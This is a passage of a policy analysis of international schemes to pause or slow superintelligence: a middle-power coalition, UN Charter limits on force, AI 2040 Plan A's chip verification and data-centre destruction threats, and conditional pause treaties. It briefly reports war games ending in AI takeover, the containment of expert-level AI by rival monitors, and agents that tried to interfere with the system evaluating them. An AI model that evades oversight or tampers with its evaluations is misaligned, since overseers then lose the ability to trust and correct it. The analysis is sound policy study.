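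The agreement would take effect once its signatories had at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population. Until then, no signatory would have to confront a superpower. The European Union and India would together just about meet both conditions. The EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia would together easily have enough output, but less than 10% of the world's people. The coalition would therefore need at least one very populous country, or several large ones, whose interests would be quite different from Europe's.

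The more countries joined, the more a country would lose by staying out. The hope is that a superpower would eventually see joining as a way to undermine its rival, leaving the last holdout isolated. According to the proposal, this depends on timing. Diplomacy and trade might be enough early on, but a government that believed ASI was within reach might accept enormous temporary losses to get it.

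### How much leverage the chip suppliers have

The threshold is based on output and population, neither of which gives a country much direct influence over AI. An embargo on cars, for example, would cost a superpower money without delaying a training run. AI Scenarios identifies Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea as countries that could delay AI programmes by withholding essential supplies. Taiwan has TSMC, the Netherlands has ASML, and South Korean companies make much of the advanced memory that AI chips use. But according to the paper, the superpowers could build their own supply chains in "a handful of years".

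The superpowers would also keep the chips they already had. Suppose that a superpower's computing power had been doubling every year (an illustrative figure) while its algorithms improved threefold a year, the rate that Scher and colleagues use. Its effective computing power would grow sixfold a year before a complete embargo and threefold a year afterwards. Progress that would have taken three years would then take almost five, though smuggling or domestic production would shorten the delay.

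The embargo would affect the superpowers unequally, and the United States might lose more. The American AI industry depends more heavily on Taiwanese factories that use ASML's most advanced machines. China already cannot buy those machines and has spent years developing replacements. A coalition that meant to stop both countries could therefore help China catch up, which would give Washington another reason to break the embargo.

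The suppliers also have much to lose. Taiwan relies on American support against China, South Korea hosts American troops, and ASML's machines contain American parts. The policy analyst Anton Leicht agrees in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* that such countries have "real leverage", but he calls using it "economically suicidal".

A more general analysis of middle powers, by Small Wars Journal (2026), suggests why. It concludes that a country resisting coercion first needs armed forces that can prevent a stronger adversary from winning quickly and easily. To stay independent for long, it also needs economic indispensability, strong alliances, or both. Taiwan and the Netherlands are indispensable but vulnerable, while France and Britain have nuclear weapons but much less control over the supply of chips. A coalition could in principle combine these strengths, but France would have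 to be willing to confront the United States over Dutch export policy.

### Whether AI research can count as an armed attack

Trade restrictions may break commercial agreements, but force raises a much more serious legal problem. Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter forbids states from threatening or using force against another state's territorial integrity or political independence. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Otherwise, force is lawful only if the state concerned consents or the Security Council authorises it. The United States and China can each veto Council resolutions, so a coalition that wanted to strike either country would have to rely on Article 51. Because Article 2(4) also covers threats, a public promise to carry out an illegal strike would probably be illegal too.

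The International Court of Justice judges whether something is an armed attack by its "scale and effects", as International Law Blog's *Artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace* (2026) explains. Training a model has no violent effects on other countries, so the coalition would have to argue that the training will lead to an attack and that the attack is imminent.

Lawyers disagree about what "imminent" means. On the narrowest reading of Article 51, the attack must already be under way. A traditional alternative, named after the *Caroline* affair of 1837, also allows force against an attack that is about to happen, when there is no other option and no time to deliberate. In the Lieber Institute's *Israel’s Operation Rising Lion and the Right of Self-Defense* (2025), the American legal scholar Michael Schmitt defends a broader test, under which a state may strike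 if its adversary is committed to attacking and has the means, and if the state would otherwise miss its last opportunity to defend itself effectively.

Schmitt thought a reasonable lawyer could argue either way about the legality of Israel's June 2025 attack on Iranian nuclear facilities. But in the Lieber Institute's *Assessing the Legality of Israel’s Action Against Iran Under International Law*, Nicholas Tsagourias called Israel's action a lawful response to an imminent attack.

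Neither of them was discussing AI, and a superpower's ASI project would meet only part of Schmitt's test. The last-opportunity condition fits best, since it might be impossible to disarm a country that already controlled ASI. The superpower would not yet have ASI to attack with, but Schmitt is willing to count a nuclear weapon that an adversary is likely to acquire soon. He also gives states more leeway when their existence is threatened. A coalition could ask for the same flexibility, although the effects of ASI are unknown, unlike those of a nuclear weapon.

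The greatest difficulty is showing intent. Iranian leaders had called for Israel's destruction for decades, whereas an AI company may only want to sell a product. If the coalition fears that humans will lose control of AI, the harm would be an accident that the developers also want to avoid, so it is hard to argue that they have committed themselves to an attack.

Other lawyers reject the last-opportunity test altogether. Kevin Jon Heller argues in *The "Last Window of Opportunity" Test Is Not the Law* (Opinio Juris, 2025) that at most four states have endorsed it: the United States, Britain, Australia and Israel. The 120 members of the Non-Aligned Movement have insisted on a restrictive reading of Article 51. India and Indonesia belong to that movement, so the coalition might need to recruit countries that have opposed its legal argument.

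Heller also thinks the test is too easy to abuse. When Schmitt assessed Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, he required an actual capability to attack, but in the Iranian case he accepted one that might exist soon. Heller asks whether "near-term" means a week, a month or a year, and how likely the capability has to be. Forecasts of when ASI will arrive differ by decades, so a government could probably find one to support a strike at almost any time.

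Members could not solve this problem by writing a new exception into their agreement. In *Israel (and the United States) vs. Iran* (Lieber Institute, 2025), Terry Gill explains that the ban on force is widely accepted as a peremptory norm, a rule so fundamental that nearly all states would have to accept any exception. He finds no sign that they have accepted a right to destroy weapons programmes by force. The Security Council unanimously condemned Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor.

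Governments sometimes tolerate force that has no clear legal basis. Gill gives the American naval quarantine of Cuba in 1962 and NATO's 1999 campaign in Kosovo as possible examples. In both cases there was almost no chance of a negotiated settlement, and the force went no further than the emergency required. The coalition's earlier penalties would help it show that it had tried everything else. Keeping the force limited would be harder, because one strike might interrupt a training run but would not stop a superpower from starting another.

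Two American lawyers, Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, come closest to giving a direct legal opinion on the coalition's claim, and they reject it. In the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*, they concluded that China's AI development was "extremely unlikely" to count as an imminent armed attack on the United States. They were concerned with strategic competition and did not consider superintelligence, so a much more dangerous project might change their answer.

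Corn and Jensen think that some cyber sabotage, such as corrupting a rival's training data, would not amount to force. A state could then use it without claiming self-defence. Such sabotage might still break the rule against intervention, which forbids states from coercing one another over matters each may decide for itself. The coalition would have trouble denying coercion after announcing that it wanted to make a superpower change its AI policy.

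Another legal argument does not depend on an armed attack. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that states have an international obligation to regulate AI, based partly on the right to life. The coalition could justify diplomatic pressure on a superpower by accusing it of neglecting that duty, but the accusation would not make a military strike lawful.

Middle powers also have selfish reasons to keep the ban on force strict, because stronger states can make more use of any new exception. In January 2026, American forces raided Caracas and captured Venezuela's president, which Washington presented as law enforcement, according to the Center for International Policy's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint*. If coalition members established that a frightening forecast could justify an attack, the superpowers could later use the same argument against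 them.

### Pressure on one member at a time

Coalition members can promise to impose penalties jointly, but a superpower can still retaliate against some of them more than others. Washington could threaten South Korea's security while offering Japan a better trade deal, and Beijing could apply pressure of its own. The members with the most influence over chips might be among the easiest to split off.

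When a reader raised this problem online, one of the proposal's drafters agreed that it was a good point and said they had not had time to address it in the first version. He suggested very heavy penalties for members that defect. He also argued that members must sincerely believe in the danger. He thought a government that expects ASI to bring extinction or permanent foreign domination would be hard to bribe, while one that joined for shallower reasons might leave easily.

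Penalties would work best against small members, which might otherwise leave the burden to others and whose departure would do little harm. They would work less well against a major supplier. If the Netherlands resumed exports under American pressure, the remaining members would have to punish it just as they lost much of their leverage, and American compensation might outweigh any penalty they could impose. Severe penalties could also discourage countries from joining, since governments usually want to be able to leave a treaty if it turns out badly.

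Leicht thinks the proposal is honest about what it would take to stop the superpowers, and that this shows the plan is unrealistic. He describes it as an "all-in strategy" in which members have no way out and much to gain by defecting. He also expects Americans to resent it as an attempt to regulate their economy without their consent, which would damage support for AI safety in the United States. He would rather middle powers defended themselves against misuse of AI and protected their economies from its effects.

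His criticism is strong under present conditions. The September 2026 call for control of frontier AI showed that middle powers can act together without the superpowers, but signing it required almost no sacrifice. Leicht himself thinks that countries in the chip supply chain might try to halt AI development if it damaged them badly enough. Economic desperation could therefore persuade them to act sooner than the risk of extinction would, although governments that acted for this reason might accept compensation instead of a halt.

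### Whether the coalition would make war more likely

Economic penalties are generally less dangerous than air strikes, because they leave time for talks and a government can lift them if it has misjudged the evidence. If they slowed both superpowers equally, they could also make one less likely to attack the other out of fear of losing the race.

Complete isolation, by contrast, could lead to war. In the summer of 1941, the United States, Britain and the Dutch government in exile cut off most of Japan's oil. Japan went to war with the United States and Britain that December, and in early 1942 it seized the oil fields of the Dutch East Indies. Japanese leaders had other motives, but the embargo had convinced many of them that waiting would only weaken Japan. A superpower that had lost its supply of chips might similarly consider seizing the factories that make them, the most important of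 which are in Taiwan.

Isolation also uses up the coalition's influence. The IEA's *Free trade for a safer world* observes that states can deter an aggressor economically only if they trade heavily with it. Once members have cut all trade, they have nothing left to withhold and can only offer to restore it. Small penalties would preserve their influence for longer, but might not sway a government that expects ASI to make it supreme.

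Threats of force are less credible than trade controls. Most middle powers could not seriously damage an American or Chinese AI programme, and any that tried would risk overwhelming retaliation. The few with nuclear weapons could do great damage to a superpower, but AI Scenarios considers nuclear red lines "exceedingly shaky" because they would be vague and the threatened response could not come in small steps. A superpower would probably assume that France would not risk its own destruction over a training run, and if that assumption was wrong, the result could be nuclear war.

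The right of self-defence also appears to belong to individual members, which weakens the promise to escalate together. In a hypothetical coalition of 20 members, if each had an independent 1% chance per year of wrongly concluding that an attack was necessary, the chance that at least one would do so in a given year would be about 18%. Most members would lack the means to act on that mistake, but the risk grows with each member that can. Requiring a majority vote would stop most isolated errors from leading to an attack, but not errors that members shared because they relied on the same intelligence.

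A coalition that limited itself to trade controls and graduated sanctions would probably be less likely to start a war than one that also threatened military strikes. It would lose little deterrence, since few of its members could carry out such a threat. The proposal's drafters would object that a superpower close to ASI might ignore sanctions. They hope that economic pressure would at least slow the superpowers' programmes and give middle powers time to prepare stronger military deterrence. During that time, a superpower would know that its opponents were arming to stop it but were still too weak to do so.

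## A scheduled pause and restart: AI 2040 Plan A

*AI 2040: Plan A*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, proposes that AI development continue under joint American and Chinese supervision until AI matches the best human experts, pause there for some years, and then go on to superintelligence around 2040. The middle-power coalition and the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted would both halt work on more capable AI without a fixed date for resuming it.

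The AI Futures Project is a nonprofit whose earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, described a race to superintelligence ending in human extinction or a permanent concentration of power. Its Plan A, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen and four co-authors, is also a year-by-year story, but they offer it as a recommendation, not a forecast. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an Astral Codex Ten post by Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, explains that the story assumes the United States makes good decisions while other governments follow their own interests and cheat when it suits them. Kokotajlo and his co-authors put the chance that governments will adopt something like Plan A at 5–20%, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), an 80,000 Hours interview with Kokotajlo.

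### The timetable

Without an agreement, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 in the scenario. Plan A delays it by ten years.

| Date | What happens in the scenario |
|---|---|
| 2027 | The United States funds monitoring hardware and builds up its regulators' expertise |
| 2028 | AI dominates the presidential election |
| 2029 | The United States and China reach an agreement. All new training stops for about six months while operators refit existing data centres so that they can only run finished models |
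| 2030–2033 | Training resumes in new, monitored data centres, under a limit on capability that both countries raise together. The world's computing power grows about 100-fold |
| Mid-2030s | Capability stops rising at the level of top human experts |
| 2040 | Governments hand some powers to AI systems they have come to trust, and work on superintelligence begins |

The later dates are flexible. Alexander puts the start of the second pause in the mid-2030s, while Kokotajlo spoke of the late 2030s in his interview. The pause continues past 2040 if researchers have not yet solved the "alignment" problem of how to make a superintelligence reliably pursue the goals people intend.

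Life would still change quickly during this slowdown. AI 2040 Plan A projects that the economy would be growing by about 85% a year by 2032–33, after which governments would cap growth at one doubling a year. By 2036–37, only 8% of Americans would have paid work, and most people would live on a "citizen's dividend" from the state. These projections are among the most disputed parts of the scenario, but they explain why the plan does not stop AI in 2029. It argues that AI at the level of human experts could bring most of the technology's benefits and do much of the research needed to make superintelligence safe.

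### Counting the chips

Inspectors from both countries would first check that the few factories making AI chips deliver new ones only to licensed customers. Officials would then look for existing chips. Most are in data centres that are too large and use too much power to hide, and officials should be able to trace many of the others through sales records. Owners would then move nearly all the existing chips to licensed sites that the other country's auditors could enter.

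Companies would also have to publish their research, including model designs, training methods and logs of what their research computers are doing, though customers' conversations would stay private. Kokotajlo prefers this to monthly visits by government auditors, because a company could break the rules between visits or pass off dangerous training as safety research. Rival companies reading the logs would have the skill and the motive to expose this. He told Axios in *First look* that companies would be transparent about "everything but the model weights", the numbers that make up a trained model. The weights would stay secret because a secret project could use them to run a finished model for its research, and terrorists could use them to remove the model's safeguards.

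Scher and colleagues would make publishing much of this research illegal. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement wanted similar restrictions, fearing that researchers might discover and publish a method efficient enough to produce superintelligence on modest hardware. A co-author replied that limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI is safe, but was open to them if there were the political will. Open research makes the plan depend more on controlling chips, because a secret project could copy its competitors' published methods. Kokotajlo thinks Chinese intelligence probably has most American methods already.

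Alexander reports that AI 2040 Plan A expects 98.5% of existing chips to be found, and Kokotajlo puts the share in large data centres at about 99%. The scenario assumes a world total of about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so the missing 1–1.5% would be 2–3 million. In a side story about Chinese cheating, a secret project gets about 500,000 of them. At the chip speeds that Scher and colleagues assume, the project could perform 10²⁴ FLOP, their limit for a training run, in about half an hour, and 10²⁶ FLOP in a little over two days. Scher and colleagues would not let anyone keep more than 16 H100s outside monitored facilities.

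Plan A can work with so many chips missing because it is meant to keep secret projects behind the legal ones, not to stop them completely. In the scenario, about half of the world's computing power goes to AI research, which is about 200 times as much as the secret project has. This advantage would keep growing because all new chips go to monitored sites. Once the world's computing power had grown 100-fold, the secret project would have roughly one part in 40,000 of the total.

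According to Alexander, AI 2040 Plan A calculates that the hidden chips would need more than a decade to produce a decisive military advantage. That figure depends on how much computing power AI progress requires. Kokotajlo argues that if a small secret project could reach superintelligence in two years, today's leading companies could probably do so in a few months, making the current race even more dangerous than he thinks. This is a good reason to prefer Plan A to the race, but it does not make Plan A safe in that case, because the legal projects would be holding back while the secret one went as fast as it could.

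### Which parts of the system exist

Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the two governments could begin verification today by sending people to check that the chips in each other's data centres are unplugged and cold. But unplugging the chips would also shut down the AI services that businesses rely on. To keep those services running, engineers would need to build kits that prevent existing data centres from training models, and monitoring devices for new ones. He estimates that a crash programme would take 6 to 18 months and that the initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion. Monitoring would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre.

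Other parts of the plan are further from being feasible. Auditors might one day bring an AI that searches a company's confidential records, reports only whether it found a violation, and is then deleted. Kokotajlo says this technology does not really exist yet. The scenario also requires AI companies to protect their models against a determined foreign government, which they cannot yet do.

According to Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, the project itself rated core verification work on physical inspection, reporting integrity, large-scale monitoring and protection against side channels (indirect leaks of information) as either not started or not on track. Friedman doubts that governments could get from there to worldwide enforcement in about three years. They could fall back on checking by hand that chips are off, but this would be expensive,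 and they would be under pressure to stop before the replacement was ready.

The schedule may also start too late. Kokotajlo thinks it as likely as not that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, the year before the agreement in the scenario. He now wishes the scenario had shown the United States regulating its own companies first and then asking China to do the same. For example, the government could limit companies to using 20% of their computing power for research and training; he thinks they now use perhaps half. He guesses that the limit would slow progress by 25–50%, and that China would slow down too because it copies so much from American companies.

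### What happens when a party cheats

In the side story, China hides a secret project beneath a hydroelectric power station and supplies it with smuggled chips. AI 2040 Plan A estimates how much electricity the project would need and how quickly it could advance, and predicts that it would fail. If governments suspected such a project, they could let legal projects go faster to stay ahead. This is an advantage over a complete halt, but a false suspicion could speed up the development that the agreement is supposed to slow.

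Cheating in a monitored data centre should show up quickly in the public logs. Disagreements between governments about whether something is dangerous are harder to handle. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning while it works. Such AI would be valuable, but safety tests done before its release would no longer be reliable. Chinese regulators see no problem, while American regulators want a ban. The two presidents bargain and threaten until Xi Jinping agrees to a ban in both countries. Kokotajlo says governments could use ordinary forms of pressure, such as tariffs, in such disputes.

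As a last resort, each country could destroy the other's new data centres, a policy AI 2040 Plan A calls "mutually assured compute destruction". Chips could need regular codes from the rival government, much like the expiring licences Scher and colleagues mention. Alternatively, the United States could build its new data centres in Mongolia and China could build its own in Canada, where the rival's army could easily reach them. The owner would presumably wreck its own chips rather than let the rival capture them. Chips from before the agreement would not be exposed in this way, so destroying the new data centres would return the world roughly to its 2029 balance of computing power.

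Under MAIM, by contrast, the targets are usually on the rival's own territory. Destroying chips by withholding a code, or seizing a site in Mongolia, should kill fewer people and be harder to mistake for the start of a general war. Kokotajlo wants the arrangement to be "an off-ramp from World War III rather than an on-ramp", but admits that it could still lead to such a war. Friedman thinks such exposed and valuable sites would invite pre-emptive attacks or hasty destruction during a false alarm. The plan also requires countries willing to host the sites. When an interviewer doubted that Canadians would agree, Kokotajlo answered that some other country could take their place in return for money and influence.

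Third states that refused to join would have trouble buying new AI chips. Those that joined would get access to the AI, a share of the wealth and perhaps data centres of their own. Kokotajlo expects most major countries to join within a year or two, forming a "Consortium". Friedman replies that Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands have interests of their own and would demand concessions for their help.

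Taiwan is the most serious difficulty. Alexander writes that the chip companies and factories are all in the United States, China or "client states kept on very short leashes". But joint control of the chip supply would presumably require Chinese inspectors in Taiwanese factories. Because Beijing claims the island as its own, Taiwan's government might see the inspectors as a step towards annexation. Kokotajlo lists a war over Taiwan among the events that could end the agreement, so a verification system that increased tension there could cause the agreement to collapse.

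### A faster race if the agreement collapses

Friedman reports that AI 2040 Plan A itself estimates about a 48% chance that the agreement will collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. The schedule runs for 11 years, from 2029 to 2040, so the estimate apparently implies only about an even chance that the agreement will reach the end in good order.

Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* (2026), explains why a collapse would be so dangerous. The agreement holds back research methods but lets computing power grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, about five times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would therefore take about two weeks in 2033 (25 times as fast) and less than a day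 in 2040 (about 600 times as fast). By then, many more companies and countries would also have enough chips to start one.

The threat to destroy data centres is supposed to prevent this, but Davidson doubts that governments would carry it out. The fear of retaliation that deters nuclear attacks would protect the cheater, because a government that destroyed a rival's chips would lose its own in return. It would also have to destroy the chip factories and robots that could quickly replace the rival's chips, and by then these could make up most of the physical economy. China would have a further reason to hesitate, because losing chips on both sides would reduce its computing power from about half of America's to about a tenth.

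Kokotajlo replies that the loss to governments that destroy data centres is intentional, because it should stop them from doing so over ordinary disputes. If they were unwilling to accept that loss even when a rival was heading for superintelligence, they would presumably have concluded that the danger was fairly low. But they might be wrong. Kokotajlo says his greatest worry about Plan A is that regulators will mistakenly approve a dangerous system.

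Davidson suggests having highly reliable AI systems bomb data centres whenever they detect a violation, without waiting for a human decision. That would make the threat more believable, but a faulty detector could destroy much of the world's economy. This arrangement would also give AI systems control over military force, one of the dangers containment is meant to prevent.

His other, less drastic suggestion is that governments stop building data centres and let AI improve slowly through better software. If the agreement broke down, countries would need time to build more chips. Kokotajlo considers this "a very reasonable alternative", but notes that nobody can uninvent an algorithm, and that new designs are more likely to defeat existing safety methods than larger versions of familiar ones. Extra chips would also let companies choose safe designs that are less efficient. Davidson answers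 that governments could start with software and add chips later, whereas removing data centres once people depend on them would be very hard. Both approaches would be difficult to reverse, so Plan A's is better only if governments could destroy the chips and were willing to.

The AI Futures Project has run about 100 war games on the race to superintelligence. In about ten of them, the United States and China had already agreed in principle to something like Plan A when the game began. Those games went better on average, but some still failed. In roughly two, governments limited computing power without making research transparent. They learned little about alignment over several years, and then a new American administration lifted the limits and misaligned AI took over. The games illustrate how an agreement might collapse, but they can't be used to estimate how likely that is, and they leave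 out the difficulty of reaching an agreement.

Kokotajlo puts the chance of a total catastrophe at about 15% even if governments adopt Plan A. This is quite optimistic given the 48% chance of collapse or serious impairment, because fewer than a third of such breakdowns would end in catastrophe even if every catastrophe followed a breakdown. That makes sense only if one expects governments to destroy the extra chips in time, or safety research to have advanced enough to make a much faster race survivable.

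### Who would decide, and who could abuse the system

Under Plan A, each country would regulate its own companies and put pressure on others when it disliked what they were doing, with no world regulator. A blog post, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that this leaves out the main thing a treaty should provide, a way to settle disagreements. Two governments would give each other the power to cripple their economies, with no procedure to follow before using it. The post asks whether the plan is "to have a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". A government might also destroy the data centres for reasons unrelated to AI safety, for example because its own economy depended on them less than its rival's did.

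One Plan A author replied that transparency and the threat of destruction would be an improvement even without such a procedure, and invited suggestions for a better one. That may be true compared with an open race. But the plan will produce many disputes about ambiguous research, and governments would be more likely to handle them calmly if they had agreed beforehand on deadlines, evidence and a neutral body to hear both sides. A penalty between tariffs and destroying whole data centres, such as switching off one company's chips for a month, would also help.

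"AI 2040 Plan A" is designed to prevent anyone from gaining too much power. Several companies in different countries would reach similar capabilities, so none would have an overwhelming lead. Published training methods would make it harder for a company or a president to give an AI secret loyalties, and the citizen's dividend would protect people whose labour was no longer needed.

*Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that the monitoring itself would be dangerous because governments could physically tap the computers that run almost all AI. If people use AI to run businesses and plan election campaigns, those taps would reveal nearly everything. Under the plan, companies would guarantee not to store some users' conversations. But according to the post, the plan reserves only about 100,000 H100-equivalents, about one millionth of the total, for services with a full guarantee. It reserves another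 100 million for services with a weaker guarantee and allows up to 100 billion with no such protection.

One author replied that Plan A would still work with much more private computing, and that every alternative except a complete shutdown would lead to worse surveillance. The first point is more useful because it means governments could expand the guarantee without giving up the plan, if they were willing to. Publishing research protects citizens from hidden designs in the AI, but does little to stop officials from reading what citizens write to it. In one war game, people solved alignment, but the American president became a dictator and divided the world with Xi.

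### Whether governments would agree

Friedman thinks "AI 2040 Plan A" mistakes a shared interest for an acceptable bargain. China would gain American research and time to catch up, which Washington might refuse to give. If the United States kept a decisive lead, Beijing would see the agreement as an attempt to hold China back. Inspections would not resolve this conflict, and they would also require some trust. Each side would have to believe the other's initial count of its own chips, rely on the inspectors and their equipment, and hope that the inspections were not a cover for espionage.

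Kokotajlo admits part of this problem. Because of smuggling, the Chinese government may not know where all the chips in China are, so it might be unable to prove it was being honest even if it were. He would either enforce American export controls properly or abolish them.

He also accepts that China has little reason to sign while its leaders think time is on their side and do not worry about losing control of AI. He expects them to change their minds if they realise they cannot catch up. *Is it Actually a Deal?* doubts they will, given China's strength in electricity, robots and many other industries. An author answered that if China did catch up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal. But this requires the country that is behind to realise it is behind while the leader can still gain from a deal.

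Friedman notes that American politics is also an obstacle, because companies own the data centres, Congress controls spending, courts protect property and the Senate must approve formal treaties. Kokotajlo answers that political limits can change quickly. In 2026, the Trump administration went from opposing AI regulation to using export controls to stop the deployment of a Claude model. This shows that a president can act suddenly against one company, but maintaining an agreement with China through several elections is much harder. Friedman would prefer to begin with narrower steps, such as crisis hotlines, limited inspections of civilian data centres and shared tests for specific dangers.

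Other critics reject the premise. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), quotes the journalist Timothy B. Lee, who finds the scenario implausible because he doubts that superintelligence would be nearly all-powerful. Mowshowitz disagrees with Lee but says people who do not expect superintelligence soon should oppose Plan A. Alexander tries to win over accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, by arguing that the supervised economy would grow faster than they predict. This argument could appeal only to those who share his expectations about AI.

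### The choice between Plan A and a long halt

*AI 2040 Plan A* also describes, with some sympathy, a "Plan S" that would shut down the development of more capable AI. A passage quoted by the blogger hardlyworking1 in *Executive summary* (2026) says people should prefer Plan S if they expect the agreement to be stable and see little safety benefit in more capable AI early on. *AI 2040 Plan A* recommends Plan A instead, on the expectation that a shutdown would collapse within a decade or so. Alexander points to the nuclear arms treaties between Washington and Moscow, which lasted a few decades, and to the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which lasted barely two years. He also expects better chips and algorithms to erode a shutdown, as they would MIRI's treaty.

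Plan A depends on people being able to control AI as capable as top human experts, even if they cannot fully trust it. The systems would run in guarded data centres with connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades. AI from other companies and countries would monitor them, and human teams would keep testing the defences. Alexander concedes that none of this would contain a superintelligence. But billions of expert-level systems could do a great deal of alignment research, which Kokotajlo doubts humans alone could finish in a decade.

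Nate Soares, of MIRI, told Mowshowitz's readers that he expects this to fail because people working with such systems would probably settle on wrong answers about alignment and press ahead. He does not consider Plan A hopeless, though, because it might produce evidence that persuades leaders to switch to a shutdown. But leaders would have to make that decision when most people's incomes already depended on AI, which would make it much harder than in 2029.

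The pause would also begin when AI was already very close to becoming dangerous. AI 2040 Plan A estimates that, without restrictions, AI would take only about two months to advance from the level of top human experts to superintelligence. If the extra chips shortened this as much as Davidson's figures suggest, the same advance might take two or three days by 2033. Other governments would have almost no time to respond to a violation, and the pause would have to hold for years under those conditions.

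The expectation that treaties collapse is therefore a weaker argument for Plan A than it first appears. If a long halt broke down, the race would resume with less capable AI than under Plan A, and with far fewer chips if the halt had also limited chip production. The race would be nearly over when it resumed if Plan A broke down in the mid-2030s. In return for this risk, Plan A offers several years of safety research by expert-level AI, but people who doubt that they could trust the results have little reason to prefer it to a halt.

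## Pauses conditional on warning signs or on a rival's restraint

Plan A restricts AI development from the day governments sign it. The least restrictive proposals let every developer carry on until a model fails a specified test, an agreed warning sign appears, or rivals verifiably stop too. If the danger never comes, such an agreement imposes little beyond monitoring, and governments have much less to enforce than under Plan A.

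*Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) describes four versions of a conditional pause for AI companies. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, or agree among themselves to pause under certain conditions. They could share one auditor and all pause if any company's model failed its tests. In the last version, the law would require them to test their models for dangerous capabilities and pause if they found any.

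### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) applies the idea to states. It reviews proposals published since 2023, which would regulate models above training compute thresholds ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. The paper's own Conditional AI Safety Treaty would leave AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models, to set and revise the threshold. A developer that crossed it would have to accept testing but could continue. The treaty would ideally cover civilian and military models, and would need both the United States and China as members.

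The institutes, or other public bodies, would test each model at intervals during its development, with access to some or all of its inner workings. Accredited private auditors could check the company's security and how it handles risk. An institute could also demand a "safety case", a structured argument that the risk stays below a stated number. American nuclear regulators, for example, set a goal of less than one case of core damage per reactor in 10,000 years.

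If an institute finds that a model poses "unacceptable risk", whether from loss of control, another malfunction or malicious use, the member states must ensure that development of the model stops. International inspectors might help check compliance, but each government would be responsible for stopping its own developers.

The wording does not make clear what should happen when testers are unsure. Scholefield and colleagues write that the institutes "should be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, which puts the burden of proof on the developer. But states have to act only when an institute determines that the risk is unacceptable, which shifts the burden to the testers. Many results will fall between these two standards. Small changes to the prompts can alter a model's scores considerably, and the British institute says its tests cannot certify a system as safe.

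Scholefield and colleagues also discuss Luca Righetti's argument that a model that cannot do a dangerous task is probably safe in that respect, but one that answers biology questions well may not be able to help a novice build a weapon. Righetti wants tests that would plainly justify a pause, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a bioweapon with the model's help. Such a trial would persuade more people than a quiz, but it would take much longer, and the developer would presumably keep training in the meantime.

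Each institute may be able to test thoroughly only the models developed in its own country, so the others would have to accept its verdict. This partly avoids an obstacle described by Chatham House, which is that China refuses to give third parties access to confidential model weights and training processes. But it also means that Washington and Beijing would each rely on the other's officials to declare their own country's models too dangerous. Even friendly governments cannot count on access. In September 2026, Anthropic decided not to submit its Claude Mythos 5.1 model to the British institute, according to White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*.

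### Wagman's warning signs and brakes

Shlomit Wagman, who once led Israel's authority against money laundering and terrorist financing, assumes that the United States and China will not trust each other. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026), she argues that they need to agree only on a few outcomes that neither wants, such as AI systems that copy themselves autonomously, evade oversight or enable a catastrophic biological or cyber attack. They do not, she writes, need to agree about privacy, censorship or military AI.

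The two governments would agree in advance on early signs that such capabilities were approaching. Wagman suggests rapid growth in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, increasingly sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their evaluations, and sharp progress towards dangerous biological or cyber skills. Other signs could include unusual jumps in the use of compute and development practices that leave people much less able to see what their systems are doing. If the signs showed that a dangerous capability was approaching faster than the safeguards against it, specified development steps would slow or stop before anyone reached it. She considers this more realistic than negotiating a permanent speed limit.

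Her warning signs come earlier than those in most incident-reporting schemes but are vaguer. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* offers a possible definition of a critical incident that includes the theft of model weights, a significant loss of control and an autonomous cyberattack that causes harm. Companies would have about 72 hours to report one. Officials could recognise most of these events fairly easily, but some of the damage would already have happened.

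Two of Wagman's signs had arguably appeared before she published her list. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude models had written more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase in May, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Wagman says that the agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to interfere with the system evaluating them. Without agreed numbers for the signs, governments could defensibly have disagreed about whether these events justified a pause. Those in favour could have cited both, while those against could have replied that writing code is only part of research and that Anthropic still found large gaps in Claude's judgement about which goals to pursue.

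Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible. She wants cheating to be easy enough to detect, and costly enough, that complying becomes the rational choice. Her earlier article, *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing* (Wagman, 2026), suggests how to impose those costs, using the model of the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. Expert panels from the public and private sectors would judge whether states and companies met agreed criteria. Those that did would gain market access and cooperation, while the others would face escalating costs. She thinks a broad coalition such as the G20 would have to back any understanding between the United States and China.

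Such pressure works best on a country that needs access to larger markets, and the United States and China are the largest. The rest of the G20 would struggle to make either of them comply, much as the coalition of middle powers would. Financial regulators can also discover a bank's failures years later and still punish them usefully, whereas a pact against losing control of AI may have to work the first time.

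### What the AI companies offered

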